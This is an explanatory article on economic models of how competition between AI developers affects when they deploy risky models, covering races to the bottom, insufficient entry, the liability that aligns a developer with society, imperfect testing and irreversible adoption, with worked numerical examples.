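# How competition distorts AI developers' decisions to deploy risky models: premature deployment and insufficient entry

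## The choice between deploying now and testing first

A company that has trained a new AI model has to decide when to deploy it, or release it to users. Deployment starts to bring in revenue, but it also exposes any faults in the model. Developers of large AI models understand little about how their systems work inside, and much of a model's behaviour emerges from training without any engineer having specified it, so nobody can be sure before deployment that a model is safe. A developer can reduce this uncertainty by testing the model first, but it earns no revenue from the model in the meantime.

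Competition can distort this decision, and the common worry is that it will make companies rush to deploy. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 33,000 people signed it. That autumn Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, warned of a "race to the bottom". Economists have since studied when such a race would happen, and some have found that competition can also make companies hold back.

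*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) covers both possibilities in one model of two competing developers. In a race to the bottom, both deploy early, although they would earn more in total if both waited, because each wants the head start or fears leaving it to the other. In what the paper calls insufficient entry, fewer developers deploy early than would be best for the pair, because each prefers to let its rival go first and learn from the result.

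Here, "entry" means early deployment by a company that already has a model and is free to release it. Insufficient entry means that too few companies deploy early because each one waits. The price of computing power or a licensing rule may also keep would-be developers out of the market, but those barriers need separate analysis.

### Whose gains and losses count

Calling a deployment premature or overdue requires a standard to compare it with. A developer left to itself weighs its own profit against its own losses, which leaves out many of the effects on other people. If a model helps criminals break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the damage, and if it works well, many users get more out of it than they pay for. Economists call such harms and benefits to others externalities.

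Liability shifts some of the loss from a model's harm back to its developer, for instance when a court orders the developer to compensate the victims. In the notation of Choi and colleagues, D is the total harm an unsafe model does to society, and L is the developer's liability, which is at most D. The developer can ignore the remaining harm, D − L. Paying L moves money from one party to another without reducing the damage, so a calculation of society's losses counts D and leaves out L.

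Two developers' deployment dates can be judged against two standards. The joint-profit benchmark is the pair of dates that a single owner of both firms would choose to maximise their combined profit. The social optimum is the pair of dates that maximises welfare, which includes consumers' benefits and all of the harm. Any gap between the rivals' actual dates and the joint-profit benchmark must come from the rivalry, because the firms' models and liabilities are the same in both cases. A gap between the joint-profit benchmark and the social optimum comes from externalities, so merging the firms would not remove it.

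Maximising the firms' joint profit does not necessarily serve the public. Two firms with little liability might maximise their combined profit by releasing dangerous models at once. Competition would then cause no distortion by the joint-profit standard, even though the public would have good reason to object. With insufficient entry, firms wait longer than would maximise their joint profit, but they may be waiting about as long as the public would want. Choi and colleagues therefore define each distortion twice, once against the firms' joint profit and once against the public interest.

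### A single developer's options

Knowing what a developer would do alone makes the effect of a rival easier to see. Choi and colleagues model this case with one developer, one AI model and two periods.

The AI model is either safe or unsafe. Before any test or deployment, the probability that it is unsafe is λ, the prior risk. A safe model earns the developer a profit of 1 in each period it is on the market and gives consumers a further benefit of C. (The profit of 1 is only a unit of measurement, so an L of 2 means a liability twice as large as one period's profit.) An unsafe model causes the harm D as soon as it reaches the market, and the developer pays L. The weight of the second period relative to the first is δ, which is below 1 if the developer cares less about later money or the second period is short, and can be above 1 if the second period is much longer than the first.

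A developer that deploys in the first period finds out at once whether its model is safe. If it is, the model stays on the market and earns again in the second period. If it is not, the developer pays L, withdraws the model and earns nothing more. The expected payoff from deploying now is therefore

(1 − λ)(1 + δ) − λL.

A developer that waits can spend the first period testing. The test catches an unsafe model with probability β, which measures its quality, and it never raises a false alarm about a safe one. A failed test thus proves the model unsafe, while a pass only makes safety more likely. After a pass, the developer's estimate of the risk falls from λ to λ(1 − β)/(1 − βλ). Having earned nothing in the first period, the developer releases the model in the second if it has passed. A safe model always passes and earns 1. An unsafe model slips through with probability 1 − β and costs L.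 The expected payoff from testing first is

δ[(1 − λ) − λ(1 − β)L],

or zero if that expression is negative, because a developer with so little faith in its own test would drop the model.

Subtracting the payoff from testing (where it is positive) from the payoff from deploying now leaves

(1 − λ) − λL + δλ(1 − β)L.

The part (1 − λ) − λL is the expected value of a single period on the market. If it is positive, the developer has no reason to wait. The dilemma arises only when it is negative, which happens when λ exceeds 1/(1 + L). Deploying such a model loses money on average in the first period. The remaining part, δλ(1 − β)L, still favours deployment. It is the saving from learning on the market whether the model is safe. Deploying now exposes an unsafe model that a test would have missed, so the model is gone before it can cost the developer L in the second period.

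First-period deployment is in this sense an experiment, which a developer may run at an expected loss to gain information. Users bear part of the cost to the extent that D exceeds L.

### An example in numbers

Suppose δ and L both equal 1, so that the two periods count equally and an unsafe model costs its developer one period's profit. If the prior risk λ is 0.6, deploying for one period has an expected payoff of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so a developer that considered only that period would not deploy the model.

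Deploying now and staying on the market if all goes well yields 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 = 0.20. The possibility of a second safe period turns the loss into a gain. Whether testing first yields more depends on how accurate the test is. If it catches nine unsafe models in ten (β = 0.9), testing first yields 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.34, so the developer tests before deploying.

If the test catches only three in ten unsafe models (β = 0.3), releasing a model that has passed it would yield 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.7, which is slightly below zero. A pass lowers the risk from 60 per cent to about 51, and with these numbers a release in the final period is worthwhile only if the risk is below 50. The developer would not release even after a pass, so testing first is worth nothing, and the developer takes the 0.20 from deploying at once. The poor quality of the test is enough to bring the release forward, even without a rival.

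The test need not be that bad to have this effect. At a risk of 0.6, the two options break even when β is two-thirds, so a developer whose test catches 60 per cent of unsafe models would still skip it. If the test is poor enough, a developer never uses it, whatever the risk. Deploying now brings a gain of 1 + δ if the model is safe and a loss of L if it is unsafe. Testing first brings a gain of 1 or an expected loss of (1 − β)L, both multiplied by δ. Testing has the lower ratio of loss to gain only if 1 − β is less than 1/(1 + δ), that is, if β exceeds δ/(1 + δ). When δ is 1 and β is below one half, the developer deploys at once if the risk is under two-thirds and otherwise never deploys.

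With the better test, at β = 0.9, the developer deploys at once if the risk is below about 0.53. If the risk is between about 0.53 and 0.91, it tests the model first and releases it if it passes. Above that, it abandons the model. A good test therefore leads the developer to delay models it would otherwise have deployed immediately, and to test some risky models it would otherwise have abandoned.

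### How much a test can find

In the model, β is a fixed number that the developer knows. Real tests are harder to grade because the faults that matter most are the ones nobody has thought of. A developer can repair a failure it has seen, such as an AI agent deleting a database or leaking a password, but kinds of failure that have not yet come up are harder to deal with. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) treats them as a statistical problem. The developer wants to know how likely the next session with the system is to produce a new kind of failure, much as a biologist who has recorded the animals in a forest might ask how likely the next one is to belong to a species not yet on the list.

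The method gives an upper bound on that probability after every test. The developer can check the bound as often as it likes and stop testing once the bound falls below a chosen tolerance, without invalidating the statistical guarantee. If the tests draw on the same kinds of task as later use, the chance of a new failure never rises as testing continues, and eventually approaches zero. In the notation used here, β grows with the time spent testing but stays below 1 for any developer that has to stop at some point, and stopping sooner leaves more failures undiscovered.

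The bound measures only how often new failures would appear, regardless of their severity. A fault that appears once in a million sessions adds almost nothing to the bound but could still account for nearly all of D. For catastrophic risks, β may therefore be quite low even after a long run of tests without failures.

Choi and colleagues also assume that testing is free apart from the delay. In *Regulation and responsible innovation*, Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026) instead give the firm a fixed stock of people and money. Whatever it spends on investigating harm it cannot spend on making the product work, so a more careful firm is less likely to have anything to sell. Whether the firm or a regulator should investigate then depends on who can do it more cheaply. The findings of an investigation are also public in their model, and proof of harm allows the regulator to fine the firm. If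 the fine takes the firm's whole profit, the firm has no reason to investigate. In Choi and colleagues' model, the developer keeps its test results private, and a larger L always makes testing more attractive relative to immediate deployment. That conclusion may not hold if a regulator sees the results.

### The liability that aligns a developer with society

Society faces the same two options as the single developer, with different stakes. A safe model is worth 1 + C in each period, counting profit and consumers' benefit together, and an unsafe one costs D. Immediate deployment is worth

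(1 − λ)(1 + δ)(1 + C) − λD

to society, and testing first is worth

δ[(1 − λ)(1 + C) − λ(1 − β)D],

or zero if that is negative. Dividing both expressions by 1 + C changes neither which of them is larger nor whether they are positive, and it turns them into the developer's own two payoffs, except that D/(1 + C) now stands where L stood. Society, in other words, would choose exactly as a developer with a liability of D/(1 + C) would. The liability that makes the developer's choice the right one is

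L = D/(1 + C).

The aligning liability is less than the full harm whenever consumers benefit at all. A developer that paid for all the harm but received only part of the benefit would be too careful, so it should bear the same fraction of the harm as it receives of the benefit. Choi and colleagues express this condition as an equality: the harm that falls on others divided by the developer's liability equals the benefit that goes to others divided by its profit. The aligning liability does not depend on λ, β or δ, so whoever sets it need not know how risky a particular model is or how good the tests are. They do need to know D and C, and estimating D is close to guesswork for a technology with no record of accidents.

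The following table shows payoffs when C = 2, D = 3, δ = 1 and β = 0.9, for which the aligning liability is 1. Each cell lists the payoff from deploying now, the payoff from testing first, and the better choice, in that order.

| | Prior risk 0.6 | Prior risk 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Society | 0.60 / 1.02: test | 2.40 / 1.68: deploy now |
| Developer, L = 0.5 | 0.50 / 0.37: deploy now | 1.00 / 0.58: deploy now |
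| Developer, L = 1 | 0.20 / 0.34: test | 0.80 / 0.56: deploy now |
| Developer, L = 3 | −1.00 / 0.22: test | 0.00 / 0.48: test |

A developer that pays 0.5, a sixth of the harm, releases the riskier model untested, although waiting would be better for society. A developer that pays the full harm of 3 delays the less risky model by a period, although releasing it immediately would be better for society. Only the developer that pays 1 makes the best choice for society with both models.

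Even a monopolist can therefore be too cautious or not cautious enough. For the largest risks, too little caution seems more likely. If D is many times what a company owns, no court can collect D/(1 + C) from it, and Figueroa and colleagues note that limits on damages often keep penalties low even when the harm is significant. Too much caution is more plausible for useful models whose faults are embarrassing or expensive for the maker but don't hurt many other people.

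### If the model cannot be withdrawn

The argument so far assumes that the developer can take an unsafe model off the market after one bad period, with no further damage. Choi and colleagues state this assumption and note that without it, the information from early deployment would have no value, since the developer could no longer act on it.

In the example above, the value of deploying now depends heavily on being able to withdraw the model. If the developer had to leave the model in place and incur L again in the second period, deploying now would be worth 2 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.40 instead of 0.20. The developer with the good test would still wait, but the developer with the bad one would now drop the model. If withdrawal only sometimes fails, and the harm repeats when it does, a failure rate of one in three is enough to eliminate the gain from deploying early.

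Some deployments are easier to reverse than others. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, but if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), it cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded. Even a company that can switch off its model may be unable to undo the changes that people's use of it has brought about. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give the example of language models in secondary education, which may be impossible to roll back once they are in use throughout schools, even if it becomes clear that they harm students' learning.

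A related assumption is that an unsafe model does its damage immediately, so one period without harm proves it safe. If the harm builds up slowly, as when people lose a skill, a first period without apparent harm would be much weaker evidence of safety, and early deployment would lose some of its advantage over testing as a way to learn whether the model is safe.

### How fast one decision-maker should go

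Acemoglu and Lensman ask the same kind of question about a whole economy. A planner acting for society can move each sector from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a disastrous use. If it does, the disaster comes at an unknown date, and some of the sectors that have switched by then cannot switch back. The planner grows more confident that the technology is safe as time passes without a disaster.

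The planner switches a sector to the technology when the extra output today outweighs the expected loss from being stuck with it after a disaster. Because that loss differs between sectors and the planner grows less worried about a disaster over time, the least dangerous sectors switch first and the rest follow. The best path is gradual, and adoption typically starts slowly and speeds up once a disaster has become unlikely.

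In the illustration, the initial probability that a disaster is coming is 20 per cent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors that use the new technology cannot switch back to the old one, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. If 20 years pass without a disaster, the probability that one is coming falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years it falls to about 3 per cent. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year. Full adoption of the new one takes roughly 40 years if it improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 per cent.

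Acemoglu and Lensman find that a better technology should spread more slowly, a result they call surprising. One reason they give is that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. The other is that when most of the benefits lie in a distant and much richer future, a few years of delay sacrifices only a small share of them. Both reasons apply only when the potential damage is large. In sectors where the harm would be smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement speeds up adoption.

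The planner in this model counts all the damage. Private firms that count only part of it adopt too fast, a version of the single developer's problem of a low L. They may also adopt in the wrong order, because the sectors where the public would suffer most are not always those where the firms would lose the most.

The year counts depend on parameters that nobody knows well, and Acemoglu and Lensman advise caution in using their conclusions. The counts also depend on the model's assumption that people learn about the danger only with the passage of time, at a pace that doesn't depend on how many sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this simplification by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread.

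Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, takes issue with exactly this. He calls it lab learning, and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which harm comes to light only through use and wider use brings it to light sooner. His planner chooses what share of the economy adopts AI in the first of two periods. Adoption brings a benefit of b per period and, if AI is harmful, damage of d, which is larger than b. If the planner can reverse adoption, going all the way in the first period is worth

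b − λd + δ(1 − λ)b,

with λ again as the prior risk. With b = 1 and d = 1 + L, this is the single developer's payoff from deploying now, term for term. The conclusion is the same too. With L and δ at 1, a planner who had no way of learning would refuse to adopt at any risk above one half, and a planner who learns by doing goes ahead at any risk up to two-thirds. (The general limit is (1 + δ)b/(d + δb). Gans's 2024 manuscript prints a minus sign in the denominator, which does not follow from the payoff.)

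If the planner cannot reverse adoption, the effect of learning by doing depends on the planner's initial estimate of the risk. An optimist, who would otherwise adopt everywhere, holds back a little to avoid a mistake that can't be undone. A moderate pessimist, who would otherwise adopt nowhere, tries the technology in part of the economy to learn whether it is safe. With the same numbers, a planner who puts the risk at 0.4 adopts in three-quarters of the economy, and one who puts it at 0.52 adopts in slightly less than half. Lab learning never gives the planner a reason to adopt sooner. It leaves first-period adoption unchanged if adoption is reversible, and makes the optimist wait if it is irreversible.

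The two analyses disagree less about economics than about where knowledge of harm comes from, and the answer probably differs by type of harm. Misinformation, the disruption of schools and the loss of jobs arise from how large numbers of people respond to a technology, which a laboratory cannot reproduce well. Gans's case for learning by doing is persuasive for these harms. But a coding agent that deletes files will do so in a test as readily as in an office, so delaying deployment to test it does reveal such faults. The case for learning by doing is weakest where the first failure could be a catastrophe, because developers would learn of the danger only as the damage occurred, though Gans is mostly concerned with more ordinary harms. The model of Choi and colleagues can accommodate both views, because in it deployment reveals everything and β measures how much a laboratory can reveal without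 deployment.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares pausing for safety research earlier or later in the development of more powerful models, and finds that pausing early is not always best. Stronger models can make safety research more productive, and what researchers learn from today's models may be less useful for later ones. But an early pause makes more of the remaining development safer, and it is the best choice in a scenario where research is equally productive at every stage and all its findings carry over to later models.

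A regulator who cannot see what developers believe about their models, and cannot rely on time alone to reveal the danger, might therefore want to decide in stages. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes that the regulator first decide whether a model may go straight to the public or must undergo a controlled trial, and after the trial decide whether to release or withdraw it.

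## How a head start brings deployment forward

A developer with a rival may lose more than a period's revenue by testing first, because the rival can use that time to take the market. Choi and colleagues study this by adding a second, identical firm, whose model has the same prior risk λ and which has the same test quality β and liability L. In the first period, each firm chooses whether to deploy or test without knowing the other's choice. In the second, a firm that tested decides whether to enter the market.

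A firm that has the market to itself for a period earns 1 if its model is safe and loses L if it is not, just as the single developer did. When both firms are on the market, they split it equally, so each earns ½ if its model is safe and loses L/2 if it is not. A firm whose model proves unsafe withdraws it, and a rival with a safe model then has the whole market in the second period.

If one firm deploys early, its model is safe, and the other firm arrives a period later, the early firm keeps a share k of the market and the later firm gets 1 − k, where k is more than one half.

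Choi and colleagues give several reasons why an early AI developer might keep more than half. Users' prompts and corrections provide data for improving the model, and a better model attracts more users. A laboratory whose model is good at programming can use it to build the next one faster. Customers also find it hard to replace an assistant that has learned their habits, and buyers may prefer a model that has survived a period of use to one that has only passed a test. However, the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright expect the data effect to be weak where rivals can obtain similar data, or where more data soon stops improving the model.

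### What going first is worth

The effect of rivalry is easiest to see with a perfect test, one that catches every unsafe model (β = 1). A firm then learns nothing from deploying early it couldn't have learned from testing. The remaining reasons to deploy early are the first period's profit and the head start.

The expected value of a single period on the market is Es = (1 − λ) − λL. As with a single developer, waiting can be worthwhile only if Es is negative. If Es is negative and the test is perfect, a single owner of both firms would test both models in the first period and release the safe ones in the second.

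Let P be the probability that both models are safe, and Q the probability that a firm's own model is safe while its rival's is unsafe. Both depend on the technological correlation ρ, which is 0 if the two risks are independent and 1 if the models are always safe or unsafe together:

P = (1 − λ)² + ρλ(1 − λ)

Q = λ(1 − λ)(1 − ρ)

A firm's expected payoff then depends on the two decisions as follows.

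| First-period decisions | Firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Both wait | δ(½P + Q) |
| Both deploy | ½Es + δ(½P + Q) |
| It deploys, its rival waits | Es + δ(kP + Q) |
| It waits, its rival deploys | δ[(1 − k)P + Q] |

Q appears the same way in every row. If only the firm's own model is safe, the firm faces no competition in the second period, whatever happened in the first, because a test or a failed deployment has eliminated the rival. The order of deployment affects second-period profits only if both models are safe.

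The preemption incentive is what a firm gains by deploying early when its rival waits. Subtracting the first row from the third gives Es + Ep, where

Ep = δP(k − ½).

Ep, the gain from going first, is the extra market share that a head start brings, multiplied by the chance of having a rival to share the market with and weighted by the importance of the second period. A higher correlation between the safety of rival models raises P and therefore makes a race more likely, because a developer whose own model is safe will more often have a competitor to get ahead of.

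Fear of missing out is what a firm gains by deploying early when its rival also does. It equals ½Es + Ep, the second row minus the fourth. Ep is the same whether the rival waits or deploys early, because deploying early raises the firm's second-period share from ½ to k in the first case and from 1 − k to ½ in the second, an increase of k − ½ either way. But the firm bears the whole first-period loss if it deploys alone and only half if its rival deploys too. With a perfect test, a rival's early deployment therefore makes early deployment more attractive.

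### Race, stand-off or patience

The outcome depends on how Ep compares with |Es|, the size of the first-period loss. If Ep is larger than |Es|, each firm does better by deploying early whatever the other does, and the firms race to the bottom. If Ep is less than half of |Es|, each does better by waiting whatever the other does. If Ep is between these two values, each firm does better by matching its rival, so there are two equilibria, one in which both deploy early and one in which both wait. In either equilibrium, neither firm could gain by changing its decision alone.

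The next table works this out for δ = L = 1 and k = ρ = 0.8.

| | Prior risk 0.52 | Prior risk 0.60 | Prior risk 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from going first, Ep | 0.129 | 0.106 | 0.091 |
| First-period loss if alone | 0.040 | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| Payoff if both wait | 0.265 | 0.224 | 0.198 |
| Payoff if both deploy | 0.245 | 0.124 | 0.048 |
| Payoff from deploying alone | 0.354 | 0.130 | −0.011 |
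| Payoff from waiting alone | 0.136 | 0.118 | 0.106 |
| Outcome | Both deploy | Either | Both wait |

The firms race if the risk is between 0.50 and about 0.56, and both wait if it is above about 0.60. They are less likely to race when their models are riskier because a higher λ increases the loss from deploying early and reduces the chance that both models will be safe.

At a risk of 0.52, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma. Each would earn more if both waited than if both deployed, but either could raise its payoff from 0.265 to 0.354 by deploying while the other waited.

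At 0.60, the game is what game theorists call a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag if they cooperate, but each will settle for a hare if he doubts the other will turn up. A firm that is confident its rival will wait does better to wait too, since deploying early would lower its payoff from 0.224 to 0.130. If it expects the rival to deploy early, it earns slightly more by doing the same, 0.124 instead of 0.118.

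Choi and colleagues call this second equilibrium a race driven by fear of missing out, and find that including such cases greatly enlarges the range of conditions in which firms may race. How often firms would reach this equilibrium depends on what they expect their rivals to do. A firm that thinks its rival will deploy early with probability p gains from deploying if p exceeds 2(1 − Ep/|Es|). At a risk of 0.60, p would have to be above about 94 per cent, but at 0.56, 5 per cent is enough. The fear is therefore most dangerous when the gain from going first is almost large enough to cause a race by itself.

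What an agreement to wait requires also depends on which of the two games the developers are playing. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, makes this point about the race to build superintelligent AI, which is likewise a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of disaster is low and a stag hunt when it is higher. In a stag hunt, neither side wants to break the agreement if it is sure the other will keep it, so the two sides mainly need to verify compliance and reassure each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by breaking the agreement even if it trusts the other completely, so something has to make breaking it worse for each side than keeping it.

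### What the race costs the public

The race at a risk of 0.52 lowers each firm's expected profit by only 0.02, but the public can lose more. With the earlier values of C = 2 for consumers' benefit and D = 3 for harm, a liability of 1 aligns a single developer with society. If both firms deploy early under these values, society gains 3 with probability 0.48 and loses 3 with probability 0.52, an expected loss of 0.12. The firms bear a third of this loss through lower profits, and other people bear the rest.

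With the right liability, the two firms would choose the right date if they decided together, but each still gains by deploying before the other, so the liability doesn't prevent the race. Choi and colleagues prove that when both periods count equally (δ = 1) and the harm D is large enough, any race that harms the two firms jointly also harms the public, even if the test is imperfect.

### A prisoner's dilemma with an imperfect test

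Flawed tests can make a single developer deploy at once, and they can also start a race between two developers. Suppose the two models are either both safe or both unsafe (ρ = 1), δ and L are again 1, and the risk is 0.6. Suppose also that an early deployer keeps 90 per cent of the market and each developer's test catches 90 per cent of unsafe models.

If both firms wait and their models are safe, each earns ½, which adds 0.4 × ½ = 0.20 to its expected payoff. If the models are unsafe, a firm loses ½ when both tests miss the fault and 1 when only its own test misses it. The expected loss is 0.6 × (0.01 × ½ + 0.09 × 1) = 0.057, so each firm's expected payoff when both wait is 0.143.

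If both deploy early, each gets half of what a single developer would get, or ½ × (0.4 × 2 − 0.6) = 0.10. If only one deploys early, it gets the whole market in the first period and 90 per cent of it in the second, which is worth 0.4 × 1.9 − 0.6 = 0.16. The other firm learns from its rival whether its own model is safe, but then gets only 10 per cent of the market, which is worth 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04.

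| | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | 0.143 | 0.04 |
| Firm deploys | 0.16 | 0.10 |

Each entry is the payoff of the firm choosing the row. That firm does better by deploying whether the other firm waits (0.16 against 0.143) or deploys (0.10 against 0.04). Both firms therefore deploy and earn 0.10 each, although they would earn 0.143 each if both waited.

The margin between 0.16 and 0.143 is small, and it exists only because the tests are flawed. With perfect tests, waiting together would yield 0.20 each, and neither firm would want to deploy alone. Waiting together becomes an equilibrium again once the tests catch more than about 93 per cent of unsafe models. But better tests don't guarantee that the firms in this example will wait. It is still an equilibrium for both to deploy, however good the tests are, because a firm that would be left with a tenth of the market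 if it waited alone prefers to deploy.

### If each firm pays in full

These results depend heavily on the assumption that two firms on the market at the same time each face half the liability. The assumption is plausible when harm grows with use. If chatbots give bad medical advice, a firm with half the users probably causes about half the injuries. It is less plausible when a single use can do all the damage. A criminal looking for help with a weapon needs only one unsafe model, and can find it whether its developer has half the market or all of it.

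Suppose instead that every firm with an unsafe model on the market pays the full L. With perfect tests, nothing changes for a firm that deploys alone, so the preemption incentive is still Es + Ep. A firm that deploys alongside its rival, however, now gets half of the first-period revenue and bears all of its own liability. Fear of missing out becomes

½(1 − λ) − λL + Ep,

which is always smaller than the preemption incentive, by ½(1 − λ). A rival's early deployment now makes a firm less willing to deploy, so there are no longer any cases in which both deploying and both waiting are equilibria.

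In the first example, both firms now wait at a risk of 0.60. At 0.52, they also stop racing. A firm gains 0.089 by deploying if its rival waits but loses 0.151 if its rival deploys too, so one firm deploys and the other waits.

More generally, with full liability and perfect tests, the two firms never both deploy early with certainty if Es is negative and δ is at most 1. When Es is negative, λL exceeds 1 − λ, so the second firm to join would lose more than ½(1 − λ) in the first period. The head start is worth less than that, because P is at most 1 − λ and k − ½ is below ½. Competition can still cause one firm to deploy when neither should under the benchmark, but it does not cause a race to the bottom in which both do.

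The second example changes in the same way. If both firms deploy, each now loses 0.20, so a firm that expects its rival to deploy does better by waiting, which yields 0.04. If the rival waits, deploying still yields 0.16, compared with 0.14 for waiting. The prisoner's dilemma has become a game of chicken, in which each firm wants to be the only one to deploy.

Partial liability can have some effect. In the first example at a risk of 0.60, the equilibrium in which both firms deploy disappears once each firm's share of the liability exceeds about 51 per cent, only slightly above the half that the model assumes. The race at a risk of 0.52 lasts until the share reaches about 71 per cent. A court that divided one loss between two responsible firms would bring the share back towards one half. Even so, the argument that firms will race to the bottom is strongest for harms that grow with a firm's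 market share, and weaker for the catastrophic misuse that people often have in mind when they warn of such a race.

### If competition lowers profits

The basic model also assumes that competition divides profits without reducing them. But rivals usually cut prices, so Choi and colleagues extend the model to let profit per customer fall from 1 to 1 − Δ whenever two firms are on the market. In this extension, consumers gain more than the firms lose.

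With perfect tests, this fall in profits weakens the race to deploy. A head start is worth only (1 − Δ)Ep, because it wins a larger share of a less profitable market. A firm that deploys alongside its rival also earns less in the first period. In the first example, at a risk of 0.60, a 2 per cent fall in profits is enough to remove the equilibrium in which both firms deploy. At a risk of 0.52, both firms still deploy unless competition cuts their profits by more than about 30 per cent.

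With imperfect tests, the effect can go the other way. Lower profits make early deployment less attractive both to each firm and to the pair jointly. In one range of risks and head starts, Choi and colleagues find that a small fall in profits changes the joint-profit benchmark from deploying to waiting in more cases than it changes the firms' own decisions. Firms then race against their joint interest under more conditions, although they deploy early less often. In a neighbouring range, where the head start is weaker or the risk higher, lower profits mean that fear of missing out could start a race in fewer cases.

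### Effort spent on safety

In this model, a firm chooses only when to deploy. It cannot spend more on making its AI model safe or on improving its test, a limit that Choi and colleagues acknowledge. Competition might affect this spending too. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety, new study finds*, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they race towards artificial general intelligence (AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people). As *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises the result, dividing the industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

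If rivalry has this effect, λ itself depends on competition, and comparing deployment dates at a given λ leaves out part of the damage. A firm might deploy on the benchmark date and still release a more dangerous model than it would have built without a rival.

### Older models of preemption

*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) models firms that choose when to adopt a new technology. With two firms, the threat of preemption equalises their profits. If leading were more profitable than following, the follower would move a little earlier to take the lead, until the advantage was gone. This result does not hold in general for more than two firms. In the two-firm case, there is also an equilibrium in which both firms adopt late, which is best for them, if the gain from preemption is small enough. Waiting is likewise an equilibrium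 in the model of Choi and colleagues when Ep is small relative to the loss from deploying early.

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) gives a numerical example of how much a race can cost the firms. A model improves quickly early in development and more slowly later, and the first firm to release takes 70 per cent of the market, however short its lead. A monopolist would release at date 2.40. A firm with a rival is willing to release at 0.38, because 70 per cent of the market with a crude model is then worth as much as 30 per cent with a well-developed model at 2.40.

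Qi's conclusion that both firms release at 0.38 does not follow from the payoffs. Each firm would get only half of the market with a crude model, so either would do better to let the other lead and release at 2.40 itself. If one leads and the other follows, each earns about 0.21, as the equal-profit result would suggest, compared with about 0.36 if both released at 2.40. The race therefore lowers each firm's profit by about 40 per cent, and users get a crude model early from one firm.

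In the same example, a firm that develops faster than its rival only has to release just before the rival would want to lead. If the rival develops half as fast, the faster firm can wait until about 0.62 instead of 0.38. A clear leader may therefore have more time than two equal competitors, at least while it knows how far behind its rival is. This differs from Qi's argument that the faster firm would release even earlier.

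### Private test results

Firms in a race may also learn from each other. *Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) studies firms that compete to be the first to invest in the same risky project. Investing costs I and cannot be undone. The project pays the first investor 1 if it is good and nothing if it is bad. While they wait, the firms watch for failures, which occur only if the project is bad. Some failures become public and others remain private. Choi and colleagues describe this as an extreme case of their own setting, in which risks are perfectly correlated and the winner takes the whole market, though the project does not harm outsiders.

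Private failures create a winner's curse. If a firm can still be first, that may be because a rival that would have invested saw a failure and quietly gave up, so winning the race is bad news. The same effect appears in the second example above. If both firms wait and one then finds itself alone on the market, it knows its model is unsafe, because two safe models would both have passed their tests.

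The winner's curse makes firms wait longer when failures are private. Bobtcheff and colleagues find that publishing failures does not lead to better decisions if the firms are identical and the winner takes everything. Suppose that a project has an even chance of being good, costs 0.6, and pays 1 if it is good. Competition pushes the firms to invest as soon as the probability that it is good reaches 0.6, when the expected profit is zero. They invest in every good project and two-thirds of the bad ones, whether failures are public or private. With two firms, making all failures public halves the time before they are first willing to invest, because they learn faster and use the extra knowledge to move sooner instead of choosing more carefully.

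Firms that coordinated their investment would gain from publishing failures, but rivalry eliminates this gain. Publishing them may even harm society. If a bad project does more damage to the public than to the investor, and the public's benefit from a good one does not make up for it, society is better off when firms invest later, and keeping failures private delays investment.

The result changes if one firm discloses more than the other. A firm that keeps its failures secret while its rival publishes can learn faster and is under less pressure to move early. In the same example, if one firm discloses everything and the other nothing, their combined profit rises from zero to about 0.067, all of which goes to the secretive firm. Each firm would therefore prefer its rival to be the one that discloses. When Bobtcheff and colleagues let the firms choose their disclosure policies, a moderate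 reward for disclosure works best, because a large reward leads both firms to disclose and a small one leads both to keep their failures secret.

Few real races give the winner everything. Bobtcheff and colleagues cite an estimate that molecular biology papers beaten to publication receive only about 20 per cent fewer citations. If citations were market share, the first firm's share, k, would be about 0.56. Requiring all firms to publish their failures becomes more useful as the second firm earns more, so Bobtcheff and colleagues recommend reducing the advantage of being first before imposing that requirement.

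## How waiting for a rival leaves too few early deployments

A developer that waits loses customers to a rival that deploys early, but it also learns from what happens to the rival's model. Choi and colleagues note that developers adapt most advanced language models from a small set of foundation models, so nearly all AI systems may inherit the same flaws. If two models share flaws, a public failure of one raises the estimated risk of the other, and a success lowers it.

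A developer that has waited therefore has both its own private test result and its rival's public record by the second period. Suppose that the prior risk is 0.6, the liability is 1, the technological correlation is 0.8, and the test catches 75 per cent of unsafe models. If the model passes the test, the risk falls to 27 per cent. If the rival's model has also proved safe, the risk falls to about 3 per cent. But if the rival's model has failed, the risk is 74 per cent despite the pass. That is above the 50 per cent limit for a release in the final period, so the developer would abandon the model.

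The rival's record is worth waiting for only if it could change what the developer does. With these numbers, a rival's failure would stop the release only if the correlation is above one half. With a lower correlation, the developer would trust its own test and release the model anyway.

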